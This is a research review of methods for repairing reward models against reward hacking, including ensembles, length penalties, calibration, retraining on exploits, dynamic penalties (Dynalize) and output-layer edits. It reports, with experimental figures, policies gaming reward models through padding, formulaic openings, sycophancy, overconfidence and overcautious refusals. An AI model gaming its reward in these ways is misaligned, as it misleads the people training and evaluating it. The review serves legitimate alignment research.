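Repairing a reward model often reduces the behaviour that the repair targets, but it hasn't reliably stopped reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) retrained a reward model on the exploits that a policy had found, and the next policy exploited it again. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), penalising long answers made them shorter, but accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The most favourable result comes from a short training run, in which an edited reward model reduced padding without lowering quality.

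### Averaging several reward models

Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that developers could reduce overoptimisation by training several reward models and combining their scores. This early repair didn't target any particular flaw. If the models' errors are independent, averaging five scores makes the typical error about 2.2 times smaller. But if all five models add the same 2-point bonus for a closing summary, averaging leaves that bonus unchanged.

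Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then built five reward models on each version. For a given task and model size, the accuracies of the 25 reward models typically varied by about a percentage point or less. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time, in both dialogue and summarisation. Ensembles of five beat single reward models, and ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs did best, probably because their members shared fewer errors.

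Averaging the reward models in an ensemble did not remove errors that all of them shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Later ensembles, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, used fewer computing resources by sharing most of one network or averaging the models' parameters. Models that share more of a network probably also share more errors.

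### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can push optimisation towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO with a Skywork reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran this four times at each of three penalty levels. They then asked the policies factual questions from TriviaQA and had them state their confidence in each answer.

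| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Factual accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
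| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Training without the penalty barely changed confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It made the policy more overconfident, widening the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 24 points to 43, mainly because accuracy fell, which accounts for 15 of those 19 points. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, so the drop in accuracy probably varied a lot between runs.

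Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. They cite evidence that reward models score confident answers higher and correct answers that express doubt lower. But they didn't check whether their own reward model gave higher scores to this policy's answers for sounding confident. A penalty this strong might instead have damaged the policy.

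Miao and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of penalty with PPO on three other policies. Win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that the policies refused too many requests out of caution. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and didn't count refusals in a policy trained without the penalty.

### Why side effects depend on the policy

A penalty can change other features even if the reward model is indifferent to them. By the covariance rule, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length $\ell$ changes another feature $f$ by about

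$$-\frac{\lambda\,\text{Cov}(f,\ell)}{\beta}$$

Suppose that half of a policy's answers are long, and that 40% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones express doubt. If the answers otherwise score the same, a 1-point penalty on long answers with $\beta = 1$ cuts the share that express doubt from 25% to 18%. The policy then sounds more confident, although nothing in the reward favours confidence.

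In a stronger sense of substitution, the policy exploits a second bias more because the first is gone. This can happen when training moves the policy a fixed KL divergence from its starting point. Suppose quality, length and confidence are independent and normally distributed, and the reward model weights them equally. Removing the reward for length then makes quality and confidence each rise about 22% more at the same KL divergence. The repair therefore improves the answers but also worsens the remaining bias. If $\beta$ were fixed instead, removing the reward for length would not change quality or confidence.

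Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. In the proof, the same repair to the same reward model gives identical results on every such test, but it raises true quality for some starting policies and lowers it for others, depending on whether longer answers are better or worse among each policy's own answers. The proof assumes that the test answers don't come from the policy. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, developers can reweight them to estimate the result of the repair, though this estimate, like the covariance forecasts, can miss rare exploits.

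Their broad definition of substitution counts any change in another unwanted feature when quality fails to improve, even if that feature becomes less common, as it does in the proof's example of harmful substitution. The proof therefore supports testing repairs on the policy's answers more than the idea that optimisation always finds a new target. None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with the measurements needed to rule out substitution.

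### Length corrections that pass the wrong test

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length. Post-hoc reward calibration fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Mechanistic reward shaping compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the network's internal state that separates them, and removes it. The researchers applied both corrections to five reward models and had each model pick from 64 answers per prompt.

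On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers pooled from different prompts. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one small Skywork model, the same-prompt correlation changed from 0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

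The effect on the picks was small. Calibrated reward models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons with the originals. On GSM8K math problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than one percentage point with the others.

Mechanistic reward shaping weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. Four of them then won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, but the fifth won 46.2%. So a correction based on answers to the same prompt worked better than one based on pooled answers, though it didn't help every reward model.

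### Length and sycophancy

Some biases may be hard to repair separately because a reward model represents them in similar ways. Lamparth and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that answers exploiting length bias and answers exploiting sycophancy bias produced nearly the same internal states in a reward model. A detector trained on either exploit also detected the other, and a policy trained to exploit one bias exploited both more. If the two biases are this closely linked, repairing the length bias might also reduce sycophancy, which would be the opposite of substitution.

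Chatbots' answers can show the opposite link. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of them to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. The researchers found no reliable link between answer length and the models' separate one-word verdicts.

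Penalising length could make a policy more sycophantic if its agreeable answers tend to be short. These data describe what chatbots write and don't show what reward models favour. In the GRPO runs, the length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

### Retraining on the exploits a policy found

Baldo and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-35B-A3B policy to reply to patients as a counsellor, using a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences. They measured quality with MindEval, in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients and another language model rates each conversation from 1 to 6. The MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200, while the reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

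The researchers used a list of 20 bad habits, found during a separate run, to build about 15,000 new training pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the habits and a high score from the original reward model, while the other reply had at least one habit. They trained a new reward model on these pairs plus the original 30,000 or so. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original.

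The MindEval score of a policy trained with the new reward model also rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, even though the new training data directly targeted the known exploits. Pairwise accuracy did not predict whether the retraining would help.

At least six of the 15 descriptions of exploits found with the new reward model closely match earlier ones, although Baldo and colleagues describe the new exploits as mostly different. These include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking a question, and offering a menu of options. Some exploits are clearly new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night.", which may be an overreaction to training pairs that punished long-winded replies.

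The retraining therefore may not have removed the flaws it targeted. Scoring the old exploits with the new reward model would help show whether the policy was exploiting new flaws or the same old ones, but Baldo and colleagues report no such test.

### Adding penalties during training

Their alternative, called Dynalize, changes the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits among those that scored above average for their prompt. It can add one new penalty to a list each time. A smaller language model checks every answer against the list, and the policy's reward becomes

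$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,m_t(x,y)$$

where $m_t$ is the number of penalties that the answer triggers. A reply that scores 1.2 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once would trigger two penalties and earn 0.2. A penalty leaves the list when none of the checked answers trigger it any more.

The researchers also trained a policy to write short stories and scored it from 0 to 100 on a creative writing benchmark.

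| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

At step 200, the policies trained with Dynalize still beat the best checkpoints from ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training early would not have matched them. The Dynalize policies' scores also fell after their peak, but by much less. Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

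About half of the late improvement in counselling came from one of MindEval's five ratings, which covers natural language and freedom from repeated templates. The penalties target much the same qualities, so the overall score probably overstates how broadly counselling improved. The other four ratings rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The model that proposed the penalties was also the MindEval judge, but the gaps were at least as large with two other judges. Each result comes from a single training run.

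Dynalize also improved results with the retrained reward model, but can only penalise a habit after the policy has started to show it. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" became common and kept spreading until the list included an explicit penalty for them.

### Editing the output layer

The more favourable evidence for repairing a reward model before training comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*. Their method edits only the weights $w$ of the reward model's output layer. The new weights are

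$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

where $C$ is the direction in which the internal state tends to move as a feature such as length increases, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\lambda$ at 1, moving the internal state along $C$ no longer changes the score.

In an invented example, the internal state has two numbers: correctness, with a weight of 2, and length, with a weight of 1. If longer answers also tend to be more correct, $C$ might be (1, 2). The edit changes the weights to 1.2 and −0.6, so it removes the reward for length but also gives correctness less weight. To limit such losses, Liu and colleagues reject edits that lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points.

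The method starts with prepared edits for length, verbosity, formatting, emojis, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it combines up to four of these edits, chosen by how strongly each feature affects the scores on that dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

On 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. This doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, because people had preferred the shorter answer in every pair, so always choosing the shorter one would get 100%.

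Liu and colleagues then tested one of the reward models, built on Mistral-7B, in best-of-n sampling. The original and edited versions picked from the same answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the picks for quality from 1 to 10 and judged whether they were needlessly long.

| Policy | Answers to choose from (n) | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Needlessly long, original | Needlessly long, edited |
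|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% |
| | 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% |
| | 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% |
| | 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% |
| | 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% |

The edited reward model picked fewer padded answers at every n. Quality improved only slightly, and the improvement was smaller with 256 answers than with 16, possibly because stronger selection exposed other flaws. But a simpler version with a single edit still beat the original by 0.13 to 0.14 points at 256 answers, so the trend may be noise.

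They also trained both policies with GRPO for 80 rounds and tested them on 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
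| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the growth in padding for Qwen and reversed it for Llama. It raised quality for Qwen and left it unchanged for Llama. Sycophancy was lower with the edited reward model for both policies, but only by four and eight answers in 100, so chance could explain the smaller difference and perhaps the larger one.

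Claude also judged whether answers were more confident than their evidence justified. Liu and colleagues give no figures for this, although Lamparth and colleagues would expect optimisation to shift towards confidence after a repair for length. The training was also short, at 80 rounds. Wang and colleagues found that their early ranking of reward model edits had reversed by step 200, so a good early result might not last.

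### Too few tests or too much optimisation?

These results could mean that repairs and consistency tests cover too few features, or measure them on the wrong answers. If so, covering more features should delay hacking or raise the best quality a policy reaches, and later exploits should be ones nobody had tested for. Broad enough tests would then eventually identify reward models that are safe for a given training run.

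The other reading is that any fixed reward model has flaws that a strong enough optimiser will find. In that case, even a broad repair would only postpone the decline, and developers would need to keep updating the reward as the policy changes.

Retraining the counselling reward model on thousands of targeted pairs didn't prevent another decline. Several old exploits returned, which suggests that the repair was incomplete, so poor coverage explains the decline as well as the view that fixed reward models always fail. The failure of length calibration also has an ordinary explanation, since it corrected a correlation across prompts, while selection depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. The later takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed involved patterns already on their list, so a developer could in principle have blocked them all.

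Covering every feature would still be difficult. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the Skywork reward model from their GRPO experiment. Of 17 features tested, the reward model gave higher scores to ten that a stronger language model marked down, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. A policy may never write triple spaces, though, so not all of these flaws would matter in training.

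The claim that every fixed scorer fails is also too strong for training runs of ordinary length. The answer checker xVerify-3B did not fail during the run by Huang and colleagues. However, it could compare answers with a known solution, which does not exist for counselling or stories.

The results are at least as consistent with poor coverage as with inevitable failure, and most of the runs were too short to test much stronger optimisation. Dynalize doesn't settle the question because it both covers more features and keeps changing the reward. A better test would start a new run with all 20 counselling penalties and keep the list fixed. If quality held up as well as it did with Dynalize, wider coverage would explain the improvement. If the policy found new exploits and quality fell again, that would be much stronger evidence that the reward has to change during training.
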